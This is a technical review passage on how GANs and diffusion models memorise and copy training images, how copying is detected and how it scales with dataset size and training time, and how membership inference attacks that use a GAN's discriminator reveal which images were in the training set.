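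When Gulrajani and colleagues compared the generated images with training images instead of held-out ones, the memorised training set scored almost zero. Comparing a generator's images with both sets can therefore reveal overfitting. They made both comparisons for a fairly large GAN trained on 50,000 small ImageNet photographs, using a new critic each time. The generated images were substantially harder to separate from training photographs than from held-out ones, which shows that the generator was biased towards its training set but not that any single image was a copy.

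A poor score against held-out images does not indicate copying. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN++ and a variational autoencoder, scored 16.2 and 18.1 on CIFAR-10, worse than the memorised training set did. Gulrajani and colleagues suggest the score may favour GANs because they train against a similar critic.

They also warn that small differences in the critic's design can change the result, and that a critic powerful enough to memorise generated images can also memorise the held-out images. To test how much this matters, they scored 64 GANs with 10,000 held-out images and again with 1.29 million. The scores differed but were strongly correlated, so a small held-out set may be enough to rank models. Webster and colleagues object that the method needs a new critic for every generator, which takes a lot of computation.

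Thanh-Tung and Tran found a more basic weakness, which is that a generator's copying could go undetected if its images contained noise. To imitate a generator that copies, they replayed MNIST digits with random noise added and measured the divergence with a small critic. A thousand memorised digits with heavy but readable noise scored better than all 60,000 training digits without noise. Because the noise was new each time, the critic never received exactly the same image twice and could not memorise the copies.

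To fix this, Thanh-Tung and Tran generate a fixed number of images in advance and train the critic only on those. The noise then no longer looks like variety, and adding more of it worsens the score, as it should. But the fixed set has to be larger than the training set. Otherwise, a generator could fill it with different training images and hardly repeat any.

The remedy made little difference when they applied it to real GANs, which suggests that GAN images contain much less noise than the imitation. The objection therefore matters most when someone has a reason to cheat, as in the dog competition. Thanh-Tung and Tran also propose a score that adds the largest jumps during interpolation to a measure of how far the generated images are from the training images, but they have not settled how to weight the two parts.

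### Counting duplicates

The birthday test in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* estimates how many different images a generator can produce. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above 50%, although there are 365 possible days. Similarly, if duplicates are common in random samples of $s$ images, the generator can probably produce no more than about $s^2$ different images. To run the test, one generates a sample, uses a computer to find the 20 most similar pairs, checks these by eye for near-duplicates, and repeats.

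For a DCGAN trained on more than 200,000 celebrity faces, samples of 400 images contained a duplicate at least half the time, so the model could produce roughly 160,000 different faces. Another design, ALI, reached that duplicate rate with samples of 1,000, so it could produce about a million. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the sample size needed to reach that rate ranged from 50 for cars and frogs to 500 for birds and ships.

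The test measures how varied the generated images are, and cannot show whether they are copies. A generator that reproduced each of 200,000 training faces equally often would produce a duplicate in half of all samples of about 530 images, so it would appear more varied than the DCGAN. One has to compare the duplicates with the training set to tell whether they are copies. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* made this comparison and found that the nearest training images looked different, so the problem was low variety rather than memorisation.

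The estimate can also mislead when some images are much more common than others. If a generator produced one image 10% of the time and never repeated any other, a sample of 20 would probably contain a duplicate, even though the generator could produce an enormous number of different images. Thanh-Tung and Tran add that relying on human judgement makes the results variable and prevents full automation.

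### Why the GAN's own discriminator cannot settle the question

If the GAN's own discriminator has memorised the training images, a generated image that it scores very highly could be a copy of one of them. However, there are at least two other explanations for a high score.

A generated image may score well with the discriminator simply because it is realistic. BigGAN's discriminator accepted about half of the validation photographs, so a new image can score well. Or the image may fall into a blind spot, where even a worthless image scores extremely high, as happened when Brock and colleagues froze BigGAN's discriminator.

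A high discriminator score would be a poor way to identify copies if copies are rare, even if every copy scores highly. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 generated images are copies, and that all 10 score above some threshold, along with 5% of the other images. About 510 images then score above the threshold, and only about 2% of them are copies.

A low discriminator score doesn't rule out copying either. An exact copy gets the same score as the original, and if the generator copied the whole training set, the best possible discriminator would give both the copies and the originals a score of 0.5.

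The discriminator's scores can at most suggest which generated images to examine first. Determining whether an image is a copy still requires comparing it with the training images.

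## When do image generators reproduce their training images?

Whether an image generator copies its training images depends on how many there are, how much they differ, how often each appears and how long training lasts. Most of the GANs that copied in earlier experiments had unusual training procedures, such as fixed latent vectors. In *When Do GANs Replicate?*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021) left the training procedures unchanged, varied only the training set, and found that ordinary GANs also copy if the set is small enough.

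### How copying falls as the training set grows

The team trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on random subsets of three collections: 200 to 8,000 celebrity faces, 200 to 30,000 bedrooms and 1,000 to 8,189 flowers. They generated 1,024 images with each model and measured the pixel distance from each image to the nearest training image. An image counted as a copy if this distance was at most 8,000, the loosest threshold that matched people's idea of a copy.

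Feng and colleagues chose pixel distance because a strict test suited their aim of showing that copying happens. The test misses shifted and mirrored copies, so the true share of copied images may be higher than they report.

The GANs produced almost exact copies when trained on the smallest subsets, and the share of copies fell as the subsets grew in all six combinations of model and collection. The paper's supplement, *When does GAN replicate?* (2021), reports that under a looser threshold of 10,000, 90% of BigGAN's images and 63% of StyleGAN2's counted as copies after training on 1,000 flower images. These results are compatible with those of Webster and colleagues, who found no overfitting in pure GANs but trained them on at least 26,000 face images.

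People also rated the generated images. In three of the six combinations, ratings were high for the smallest training subsets, fell for medium ones and rose again for larger ones. A medium subset probably has too many images for the GAN to copy but too few for it to learn to generate realistic new ones. Realistic images from a GAN trained on very few images are therefore a reason to check for copies.

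An experiment with artificial data seems to contradict the main result. In *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020), GANs with smaller training sets produced samples farther from those sets. But even an unrelated sample tends to be farther from the nearest training point when there are fewer of them. The GANs with less data also performed worse in general, so they may have learned too little to copy.

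Feng and colleagues did not compare generated images with held-out ones, which matters for simple datasets such as MNIST, where new handwritten digits can be very close to training digits. Both GANs seemed to copy MNIST images even with the full training set, but some of these apparent copies may be ordinary new digits.

### Predicting how many images are enough

The variety of the training images matters as well as their number, because 1,000 similar images are easier to copy than 1,000 varied ones. Feng and colleagues measured variety by intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent ways in which the images vary. If photographs of a cup differed only in the cup's angle and the brightness of the light, their intrinsic dimensionality would be 2, however many pixels they had.

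The estimate uses the distances between neighbouring images. In $d$ dimensions, doubling the radius around an image multiplies the number of neighbours within it by about $2^d$. If $T_j$ is the distance from an image to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that image is

$$\hat{m}_k = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

Feng and colleagues averaged this over all images and over values of $k$ from 10 to 20. For subsets of 1,000 images, the average was 17.3 for faces, 20.8 for bedrooms and 22.0 for flowers. The average rises with subset size, because closer neighbours reveal finer differences. For flowers, it rises by about 2.7 dimensions each time the subset doubles in size, and reaches 30.3 for the full collection.

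They then fitted a curve to the percentage of copies, $P$, as a function of the dimensionality $\mu$:

$$P = a^{b\mu - c}$$

With $a$ below 1, the share of copies falls exponentially as the dimensionality rises. Feng and colleagues describe the fall with dataset size as exponential too, but their formulas imply a power law, because each doubling of the dataset adds a roughly constant number of dimensions and so divides the share of copies by a roughly constant factor. A power law flattens out much sooner than an exponential, so eliminating the last few copies takes a great many images.

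The curve fits StyleGAN2's results almost perfectly, but the team trained StyleGAN2 on at most three subset sizes for faces and for flowers. Since the formula effectively has two adjustable parameters, a close fit to so few points is not strong evidence.

The values of $a$ and $c$ were similar in all six combinations. Someone building a new collection could therefore reuse these values, measure the share of copies for one small subset and solve for $b$. This gives the whole curve from a single trained GAN.

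The published parameters give wrong results when combined with the published dimensionalities. For BigGAN and 1,000 flowers at the looser threshold, they give a share of copies near zero, but the measured share was 90%. The team presumably rescaled the dimensionalities before fitting the curve. The example below therefore uses the real measurements for StyleGAN2 and flowers but replaces the published parameters with an assumed starting point for the curve, 100% copies at a dimensionality of 20.

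1. Train the GAN on 1,000 flowers, which have a dimensionality of 22.02. The measured share of copies is 63%.
2. Find how fast the curve falls. It drops from 100% to 63% over 2.02 dimensions, a rate of $\ln(100/63)/2.02$, or about 0.229 per dimension. The curve is therefore $P = 100\,e^{-0.229(\mu - 20)}$.
3. Relate dimensionality to the number of images, $n$. The published values for flowers follow $n \approx 3.83\,e^{0.253\mu}$.
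4. Read off the prediction. For all 8,189 flowers, the curve gives 9% copies. To bring the share down to 1%, the dimensionality would have to be about 40, which takes roughly 97,000 flowers.

The last figure depends heavily on the first measurement. If the share of copies in the small run had been 60%, the same calculation would give about 60,000 flowers. A difference of three percentage points is within the margin of error for 1,024 generated images.

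Feng and colleagues tested their method by predicting each combination from the other five. The median error in the share of copies was 2.4 percentage points when they predicted it from dimensionality and 4.6 when they predicted it from the number of images. When they predicted the number of images from the share of copies, the median error was about 1,600 images, but it was about 22,000 for BigGAN on faces and almost 15 million for BigGAN on bedrooms. These large errors arise where the share of copies is close to zero and the curve is nearly flat, which is the range that matters to a developer who wants to avoid copying. A developer can therefore use the method to identify a collection that is much too small, but not to confirm that one is large enough.

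### Brain scans and chest X-rays

Medical image collections are often small, and their images are similar. In *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images*, Akbar, Wang and Eklund (2023) compared StyleGAN with a diffusion model on such data. They had become suspicious when networks trained to outline tumours did as well with a diffusion model's synthetic scans as with real ones.

They used two collections of brain scans and two sets of children's chest X-rays, one a subset of the other. They cut each three-dimensional brain scan into flat slices. With each trained model, they generated 1,000 images and recorded each image's highest correlation with any training image. A correlation of 1 means two images match exactly, apart from overall brightness and contrast.

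| Training set | Correlation, diffusion | Correlation, StyleGAN | FID, diffusion | FID, StyleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,478 slices from 313 patients | 0.985 | 0.930 | 15.9 | 44.9 |
| 91,271 slices from 1,195 patients | 0.957 | 0.919 | 27.5 | 25.3 |
| 1,300 chest X-rays | 0.879 | 0.838 | 57.5 | 54.7 |
| 5,216 chest X-rays | 0.853 | 0.844 | 53.8 | 33.1 |

The diffusion model's images were closer to training images in all four cases, including the three in which its FID was worse, so better image quality can't explain the whole difference. In the examples Akbar and colleagues show, the diffusion model's brain slices are more or less copies of particular training slices.

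The brain collections are less varied than one would expect from their number of slices. The smaller one has about 75 slices per patient, and neighbouring slices look very similar, so the model in effect trains on many near-duplicates. Akbar and colleagues suggest this as one reason the correlations were higher for brains than for chests.

Two details weaken the comparison. The diffusion model's images also correlated more strongly than StyleGAN's with test images, which neither model had trained on, so copying does not explain all of the difference. StyleGAN's average correlation was slightly lower with 1,300 training X-rays than with 5,216, although Akbar and colleagues conclude that both models memorise more with less data. A larger training set gives each generated image more chances of a close match, which could hide a small increase in copying with the smaller set.

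Other studies of medical diffusion models report high rates of copying. Dar and colleagues found memorisation in about 37% of patient scans across CT, MRI and X-ray models, according to *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026). *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models for Brain MRI* (2025) cites earlier work in which a model trained on a small set of angiography images (scans of blood vessels) reproduced 59% of them, and a model trained on a larger set of knee scans reproduced 33%.

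By contrast, *Generating Brain MRI with StyleGAN2-ADA* reports no memorised images from a GAN trained on 3,227 brain images. The evidence for this is a nearest-neighbour check, which can easily miss rare copies. Two experts could not reliably tell the GAN's images from real ones, but the GAN did not capture the full variety of the real scans.

### Why a large collection can still produce copies

An image generator can copy an image that appears many times in its training set, even when the set is large. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery* (2023) found frequent copying by diffusion models trained on small and medium-sized collections, and detected none in a model trained on ImageNet. But Stable Diffusion, which was trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, clearly copied some of its training images.

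In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) generated 175 million images with Stable Diffusion, using captions of images that appeared many times in its training set. They used pixel distance to identify 94 training images among the results. Most of these had appeared at least 100 times in the training set, partly because the search concentrated on repeated images. Even an image that appears 100 times makes up only about one in a million of the training examples.

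Image generators can also reproduce unusual training images. Carlini and colleagues tested Imagen, a diffusion model developed by Google, by trying to extract the 500 training images that were least like the others. They recovered three, each of which appeared only once in the training set. The same method recovered none of 10,000 unusual images from Stable Diffusion. They attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller training set.

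### Do diffusion models copy more than GANs?

Diffusion models may plausibly copy training images more than GANs do, because they train by removing noise from the images themselves, and copying those images perfectly is the best solution to that task. A GAN's generator learns about the training images only indirectly. It could still copy them, so only experiments can show how large the difference is.

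Carlini and colleagues compared five GANs and two diffusion models that other researchers had trained on all of CIFAR-10. They generated about a million images with each and searched for copies of training images. A fixed distance threshold mostly picked out plain blue skies, which are close to many training images, so they instead counted an image as a copy only if it was much closer to one training image than to that image's 50 nearest neighbours.

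The diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301 different training images, and the GANs reproduced between 49 and 150. The fairest comparison is between the best diffusion model, which reproduced 301, and the best GAN, which reproduced 150, because both had an FID of 2.9.

That GAN was StyleGAN2 trained with Karras and colleagues' method for limiting discriminator overfitting, yet it copied more images than any other GAN in the comparison. Carlini and colleagues conclude that better models tend to copy more. Among the GANs, however, this relationship is weak. The second-best by FID copied 57 images, while one with a much worse FID copied 95.

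The two kinds of model also copied many of the same images. In a separate experiment with models that Carlini and colleagues trained, diffusion models reproduced 1,280 images and a StyleGAN reproduced 361, with 244 in common. If each had copied images at random, one would expect an overlap of about 10. Some images are therefore easier to memorise than others, regardless of the kind of model. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) similarly describes memorisation as the joint result of data, architecture and training, rather than a fixed property of one kind of model.

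The comparison is less clear for membership inference. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, Matsumoto, Miura and Yanai (2023) tested the diffusion model DDIM and an early GAN, DCGAN, trained on equal numbers of faces. The table shows how well an attack distinguished training faces from others. The score is the probability that the attack rates a random training face as more likely to be from the training set than a random other face, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The white-box attack on the GAN used its discriminator.

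| Training faces | White-box, diffusion | White-box, GAN | Black-box, diffusion | Black-box, GAN | FID, diffusion | FID, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.762 | 0.524 | 33.9 | 227.5 |
| 6,000 | 0.973 | 0.776 | 0.497 | 0.492 | 16.6 | 32.0 |
| 12,000 | 0.635 | 0.699 | 0.503 | 0.495 | 13.9 | 25.5 |

When the attacker had white-box access, the diffusion model leaked more than the GAN when both were trained on 600 or 6,000 faces, but the GAN leaked slightly more at 12,000. With black-box access, the attack failed against both models once they were trained on 6,000 faces.

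The comparison used equal amounts of data but was unequal in other ways. With 600 faces, the GAN's FID was 227.5, so its images were barely usable, and images from a generator that has learned almost nothing can reveal little about its training data. Output quality matters even when the trained network stays the same. When Matsumoto and colleagues generated faces with a diffusion model trained on 600 faces, using 50 steps instead of 10 improved FID from 101 to 12 and raised the black-box score from 0.539 to 0.966.

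The amount of training also differed. With 12,000 images, Matsumoto's diffusion model made 500 passes through the data and the GAN made 300. On CIFAR-10, that GAN leaked much more membership information than the diffusion model, but Carlini and colleagues found the opposite for better-trained models on 25,000 images. They also found that a diffusion model leaked steadily more as training improved its FID. Matsumoto's diffusion model had an FID of about 14 on CIFAR-10, compared with less than 3.5 for Carlini's, so it may have leaked less because its training was less complete.

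Diffusion models therefore still copy more than GANs when both are trained on the same data, and in one comparison when their FID is also the same. Which type leaks more information about membership in the training set changes with the size of that set, even when both use the same data. None of these comparisons also matched the length of training, so they can't show how much of the remaining difference comes from the type of model.

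### How training time matters

Later work on diffusion models shows why the length of training matters. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained large diffusion models on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and checked for copies throughout. At first, the loss fell on both training and validation images, and the models produced new images. Then the two losses diverged and copies began to appear. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of the generated images for the largest training set and 100% for the smaller ones.

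In these diffusion models, the training time before memorisation began was roughly proportional to the number of training images. With a fixed batch size, copying therefore begins after about the same number of passes through the data, however many images there are. In Yang and E's theory of GANs, by contrast, the best time to stop training grows only with the cube root of the number of images, so eight times as many images would double it.

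Favero and colleagues explain the proportional delay with a simplified model of training. To copy, a diffusion model has to learn to pull slightly noisy images towards individual training images. Each pull affects only a small region around one image, and the time it takes to learn these pulls grows with the number of training images. The broad features that all the images share take no longer to learn in a larger collection.

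A test with faces supports this account. Favero and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces, with no images in common, and started both from the same random noise. Before memorisation began, the two models generated nearly identical faces. Afterwards, their outputs became less alike as each model's faces moved closer to its own training set.

Stopping training early enough can prevent copying without making the images worse. The model trained on 16,384 images reached its best FID, 5.4, at about the point where memorisation began, when none of its generated images were copies.

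Repetition may also explain some of the copying by GANs that Feng and colleagues attribute to small collections. Training for the same number of steps repeats each image more often when the collection is smaller, and they did not vary the length of training separately.

### Memorisation before the first copy

A model can memorise training images before it generates any copies. In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) looked for "basins" around training images. A basin is a region of similar images that the model turns into the same final image when it removes noise. In a diffusion model trained on 1,024 small greyscale images of faces, the loss on held-out faces was lowest after 45,000 training steps. Signs of basins around the training faces appeared after 65,000 steps, and the first copy appeared after 90,000.

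Verma and colleagues searched for these hidden images by repeatedly adding a little noise to a generated image and using the model to remove it. Each cycle can move the image into a nearby basin, where it tends to stay. For one model trained on 4,096 faces, 0.1% of ordinary outputs were copies, but after 500 cycles the share was above 30%. The method also recovered training images from models whose ordinary outputs contained no copies.

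A developer who stops training only when the first copies appear has waited too long, because the basins form earlier. In the run with 1,024 faces, stopping when the held-out loss was lowest would have been early enough. Someone who has only the finished model can't check that loss curve.

Settling into a basin does not prove memorisation. Early in training on CIFAR-10, about half of the cycled images settled on stripes, plain colours or other patterns that matched no training image. This share fell to about 1% later in training.

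Verma and colleagues tried to separate 500 Stable Diffusion prompts known to produce memorised images from 2,000 others. Cycling raised their measure's score from 0.811 to 0.944, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. An existing method that needs no cycling scored 0.990, although cycling did slightly better when the false alarm rate was limited to 1%.

Rectified flow, the method behind Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, also memorises training images. It trains a network to move along a straight line from random noise $x_0$ to an image $x_1$. At time $t$, the network receives the mixture $x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$ and predicts the direction $v = x_1 - x_0$. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) used the network's prediction errors to test whether an image was in the training set. Simple images have low errors whether or not they were in the training set, so the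 test divides each error by the image's JPEG file size.

On three collections of small images, the test worked best halfway along the line, at $t = 0.5$. The reason is easiest to see for a single pixel whose values have variance 1 in both the noise and the images. The covariance between the mixture and the direction is then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_t, v) = t - (1 - t) = 2t - 1$$

which is zero at the midpoint. No linear rule can predict the direction there, so the network has to rely on more complicated patterns, and these can be specific to individual training images. When Rao and Moyer changed the training procedure to use fewer times near the midpoint, the test became less successful, while image quality held up.

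They also found that the usual gap between training and validation loss was a poor guide to memorisation in rectified flow. Verma and colleagues saw the two losses separate before any copies appeared, but they measured the loss at a single low noise level. Averaging over all noise levels can hide a difference that is large at only some of them.

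## What does access to the discriminator reveal about who was in the training set?

An overfitted discriminator scores its training images higher than new ones, so anyone who obtains it can sort a collection of images by score and expect to find the training images near the top. Researchers who study membership inference call the training images "members".

Hayes and colleagues turned this into the first membership inference attack on generative models. They released the work in 2017 and published it in 2019. The attack works as follows:

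1. Assemble a pool of candidate images that contains the training images mixed with others.
2. Score every image in the pool with the discriminator.
3. Sort the images by score and pick the top $n$ as members, where $n$ is the size of the training set.

The attacker needs no generator and trains no model, but must know $n$, the number of members. Hayes and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of the attacker's picks that are members. Because the attacker picks exactly $n$ images, this is also the share of members found.

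### Results with the discriminator

Hayes and colleagues attacked three kinds of GAN: DCGAN, DCGAN combined with a variational autoencoder (VAE), and BEGAN. In the combined model, the generator also learned to rebuild training images from compressed versions. BEGAN's discriminator is an autoencoder that scores an image by how well it can rebuild it.

The pools were 13,233 photographs of faces, the 60,000 small images of CIFAR-10 and 88,702 photographs of retinas. For faces and CIFAR-10, the training set was a random tenth of the pool. For retinas, it was the 19.7% of images that showed the more advanced stages of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The table gives the best accuracy for each pool, including results from two attacks that use the generator's images instead of the discriminator.

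| Pool | With the discriminator | Generated images only | Generated images and outside knowledge | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 37% | 58% | 10% |
| Retinas | 95% | 22% | 81% | 20% |

The face pool contained 1,323 members of the training set. An attacker guessing at random would find about 132 of them, and one with 40% accuracy would find about 529. With access to the discriminator, the attacker found all 1,323 and made no wrong picks.

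The retina result is harder to interpret because the members were not a random subset. Every member showed a diseased eye, while the non-members were healthy or had milder disease. The discriminator might have scored the members higher because it had learned what diseased retinas look like, without memorising any of them. To rule this out, the non-members would have to include diseased eyes that the GAN had not trained on. The same problem affects another test, whose training set was all the photographs of the ten people who appeared most often in the face pool.

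Accuracy rose with training time. In the test with ten people, accuracy for DCGAN was 80% after 100 passes through the training set and 98% after 400. With random faces, it reached 100% after 250 passes for both DCGAN and its combination with a VAE. On CIFAR-10, accuracy for DCGAN reached 100% after 400 passes, while accuracy for the combined model stayed between 10% and 20% until about 250 passes and then rose to 80% by 400. The generated images also improved during training, so stopping early to limit leakage might produce worse images.

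BEGAN leaked much less. After 400 passes, the attack's accuracy was 62% on random faces and 19% on CIFAR-10. Hayes and colleagues conclude that BEGAN generalises better, but their main evidence is this lower accuracy. The design of BEGAN's discriminator may partly explain the result, since an autoencoder that has learned to rebuild faces in general will also rebuild unfamiliar ones fairly well. Even so, the attack found about 820 of the 1,323 faces, six times as many as guessing would find.

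### Results without the discriminator

An attacker who has only generated images can train a substitute discriminator. Hayes and colleagues trained a new GAN with the target generator's images as its "real" examples, then sorted the pool of candidate images by the new discriminator's scores. If the target generator's images resemble its training images more than they resemble other real images, the new discriminator should score the training images higher.

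This attack found 40% of the members among the faces and 37% on CIFAR-10 when the target was a DCGAN. It used about 1.6 million generated images and took roughly 42 minutes on one graphics card. An attacker doesn't need to know the target's design, since the attack worked almost as well on faces when the target was the combined model and the attacker's own GAN was a plain DCGAN.

The better results in the table come from an attacker who already knows 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members. This knowledge raised accuracy on retinas from 22% to 81%. However, an attacker with labelled examples could learn to separate diseased eyes from healthy ones without learning anything from the GAN. The increases on faces and CIFAR-10, where membership was random, are better evidence that outside knowledge helps.

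Hayes and colleagues also tried a simpler attack that used the average pixel distance from each real image to many generated ones. It did no better than guessing, even though an attack using the discriminator of the same kind of GAN identified every training image. Averaging could still have hidden a few copies, and later attacks that compare individual images can do better.

### Why accuracy can mislead

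An attack can have a good average accuracy without identifying any member reliably. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a simple attack on an image classifier. The attack was right 60% of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members. But among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. It was good at recognising non-members, which is of little use for finding out who was in the training set.

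"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks. The first determines with certainty whether 0.1% of people were in the training set and guesses for everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's true-positive rate (TPR) at a very low false-positive rate (FPR), perhaps 0.1%. The TPR is the share of training-set members that the attack identifies, and the FPR is the share of non-members that it wrongly identifies as members. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses the TPR at a very low FPR as its main measure for privacy audits. For checking whether a model was trained on copyrighted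 works, where missing a member is worse than a false alarm, it recommends a measure that limits the share of members missed.

This criticism does not affect the perfect results for faces and CIFAR-10, because an accuracy of 100% in the attack by Hayes and colleagues means a TPR of 100% at an FPR of zero. It does affect the attack that used only generated images. On the faces, about 794 of that attack's 1,323 picks were among the 11,910 non-members, an FPR of 6.7%, which is far above 0.1%. Hayes and colleagues found that the highest-ranked picks were more often correct than the rest, but they did not report how many members the attack would find at a very low FPR.

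False positives matter more when members are rare. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, use a formula for precision, the share of picks that are correct:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of members in the pool. With a TPR of 40%, an FPR of 6.7% and 10% members, precision is 40%, as in the face experiment. If only one candidate in 1,000 were a member, the same attack would have a precision of 0.6%, so it would flag about 170 people for each real member it found.

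BigGAN's discriminator memorised training images, but its acceptance of a photograph is far from reliable evidence that the photograph was in the training set. An attacker who treated every photograph it accepted (scored above zero) as a member would correctly identify 98% of members, but would also misidentify about 52% of non-members. If 10% of the photographs in a pool were members, only about 17% of the attacker's picks would be correct. A higher threshold might work much better, but the published percentages do not show how the scores above zero were distributed.

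### Larger training sets and other GANs

The perfect results came from training sets of 1,323 faces and 6,000 CIFAR-10 images, which are small for image generation. Hayes and colleagues report that accuracy stayed close to 100% when they trained on larger shares of each pool. But when 90% of the pool is used for training, guessing is already right 90% of the time, so an accuracy near 100% is much less impressive.

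Matsumoto and colleagues used this discriminator attack to get their white-box results for DCGAN. They also reported the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, where guessing would also give 1%.

| Training images | TPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR, celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 99.5% | 19.8% |
| 6,000 | 69.8% | 8.3% |
| 12,000 | 6.5% | 2.6% |

Leakage fell steeply as the training set grew. However, Matsumoto and colleagues adjusted the number of passes so that every GAN processed about the same total number of images. A GAN with 600 training images therefore processed each one about 20 times as often as a GAN with 12,000, which may explain part of the fall.

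With 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, a true-positive rate of 6.5% would give a precision of about 42% in a pool where 10% of the images came from the training set. Jebreel and colleagues consider an attack reliable only if its precision reaches 95% in such a pool.

The smallest CIFAR-10 run also shows that a discriminator can reveal which images a GAN trained on even when the generator fails to produce usable images. The generated images were very poor, with an FID of 190, and an attack that used only those images had a TPR of 2.2%. An attack that used the discriminator identified almost every member at the same FPR.

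Larger training sets do not always prevent this. In *GAN-Leaks*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019) applied both of Hayes and colleagues' attacks to models trained on 20,000 celebrity faces. The scores below run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Model | With the discriminator | Generated images only |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 0.83 | 0.57 |
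| DCGAN | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| VAE-GAN | 0.61 | 0.50 |

DCGAN leaked more here than in the experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, where it scored 0.70 with only 12,000 faces, so the number of training images is not enough to predict leakage across experiments. Chen, Yu and colleagues also tested a Wasserstein GAN trained on 8,192 medical records, and the discriminator attack scored 0.98.

The discriminators of more recent GANs also reveal information about which images were in the training set. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* tested BigGAN, StyleGAN and MHGAN models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 (25,000 images each). Its strongest attack compared the target discriminator's loss on an image with the losses of other GANs, only some of which had trained on that image. The TPR stayed below 30% at an FPR of 0.1%. If the TPR was close to 30%, precision would be about 97% in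 a pool with 10% members, enough to meet the standard of Jebreel and colleagues. But the attack required 256 GANs, which few attackers could train, and Jebreel and colleagues count any attack that needs two or more additional models as costly.

The long training in Hayes and colleagues' experiments was not unusual. They point out that DCGAN's developers used about twice as many updates, after adjusting for training set size. BigGAN made about 280 passes through ImageNet before it collapsed, while the perfect result on faces took 250.

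Knowing the number of members is a larger advantage. If the discriminator ranks all 1,323 members above every other face but the attacker believes there are 2,646 members, half of the attacker's picks will be wrong. Hayes and colleagues suggest setting a minimum score instead of using the number of members. To choose that minimum, an attacker would need to know how the discriminator scores typical non-members. Someone who wants to know whether a single photograph was in the training set would need the same information, because one score means little without others to compare it with.

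### An attack on generated music

The discriminator attack does not always work. Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, tried it on MuseGAN, which generates music for five instruments as notes rather than audio. They trained one model on half of a collection of 21,425 pieces and another on a tenth of it. To encourage overfitting, they trained the second for 200,000 rounds, ten times as long as the first.

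| Training data | Members in the pool | Non-members in the pool | Average share of members found | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the collection | 12,992 | 13,162 | 50.4% | 49.7% |
| A tenth of the collection | 2,639 | 23,515 | 11.1% | 10.1% |

Chow and colleagues had expected the attack to find somewhat fewer than 95% of the members. They describe the 11.1% result for the smaller training set as even worse than the 50.4% result for the other, but both are close to chance, and 11.1% is lower only because guessing also succeeds less often when members are rarer.

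The study also reports an accuracy of about 82% for the model trained on a tenth of the collection. This figure counts as correct every non-member that the attack did not pick, so picking 2,639 pieces at random would also be about 82% accurate. Chow and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have been overly cautious about identifying members, but the attack always picks exactly 2,639 pieces, whatever their scores.

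At one point in training, after 80,000 rounds, the attack found 13.4% of the members, or about 354 compared with 266 by guessing. This slight signal is probably more than chance, but it would be of little use to an attacker, who would still be wrong on about 87% of the picks.

The researchers suggest that MuseGAN may not have overfitted much, because of its design or their limited computing power, or that music may be so repetitive that training pieces are hard to distinguish from others. The attack's results support the first explanation, since sorting by score would have found many more training pieces if the discriminator had scored them systematically much higher. Extra training on less data was meant to cause overfitting, but it evidently caused very little. The study therefore does not show that music is safe from the attack when a discriminator does overfit. Testing that would require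 training a music GAN until its discriminator's scores for training and held-out pieces clearly diverged, and then repeating the attack.

### Who could obtain the discriminator?

Most outsiders never have access to a GAN's discriminator, because developers need to publish only the generator. According to Chen, Yu and colleagues, outsiders can get the discriminator only if the developers publish the whole GAN so that others can continue training it. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) excludes the attack that uses the discriminator from its privacy tests as unrealistic, and *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* also describes access as unlikely in practice.

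Hayes and colleagues considered ways other than publication that an attacker could obtain the discriminator, such as a data breach or a leak of a model trained on a cloud platform. Withholding the discriminator from publication does not protect against these if the developer keeps a copy. Deleting it does, but it makes further training harder.

The attack is more realistic as a test that developers run on their own GANs, because they have the discriminator, know which images are members and can hold back others for comparison. Chen, Cheng and colleagues distinguish such an audit from an attack by an outsider, who has to choose the settings without knowing which images are members. Hayes and colleagues suggest their attack could help cloud providers check a model before giving others access, and help regulators investigate whether a developer trained on personal data without permission.

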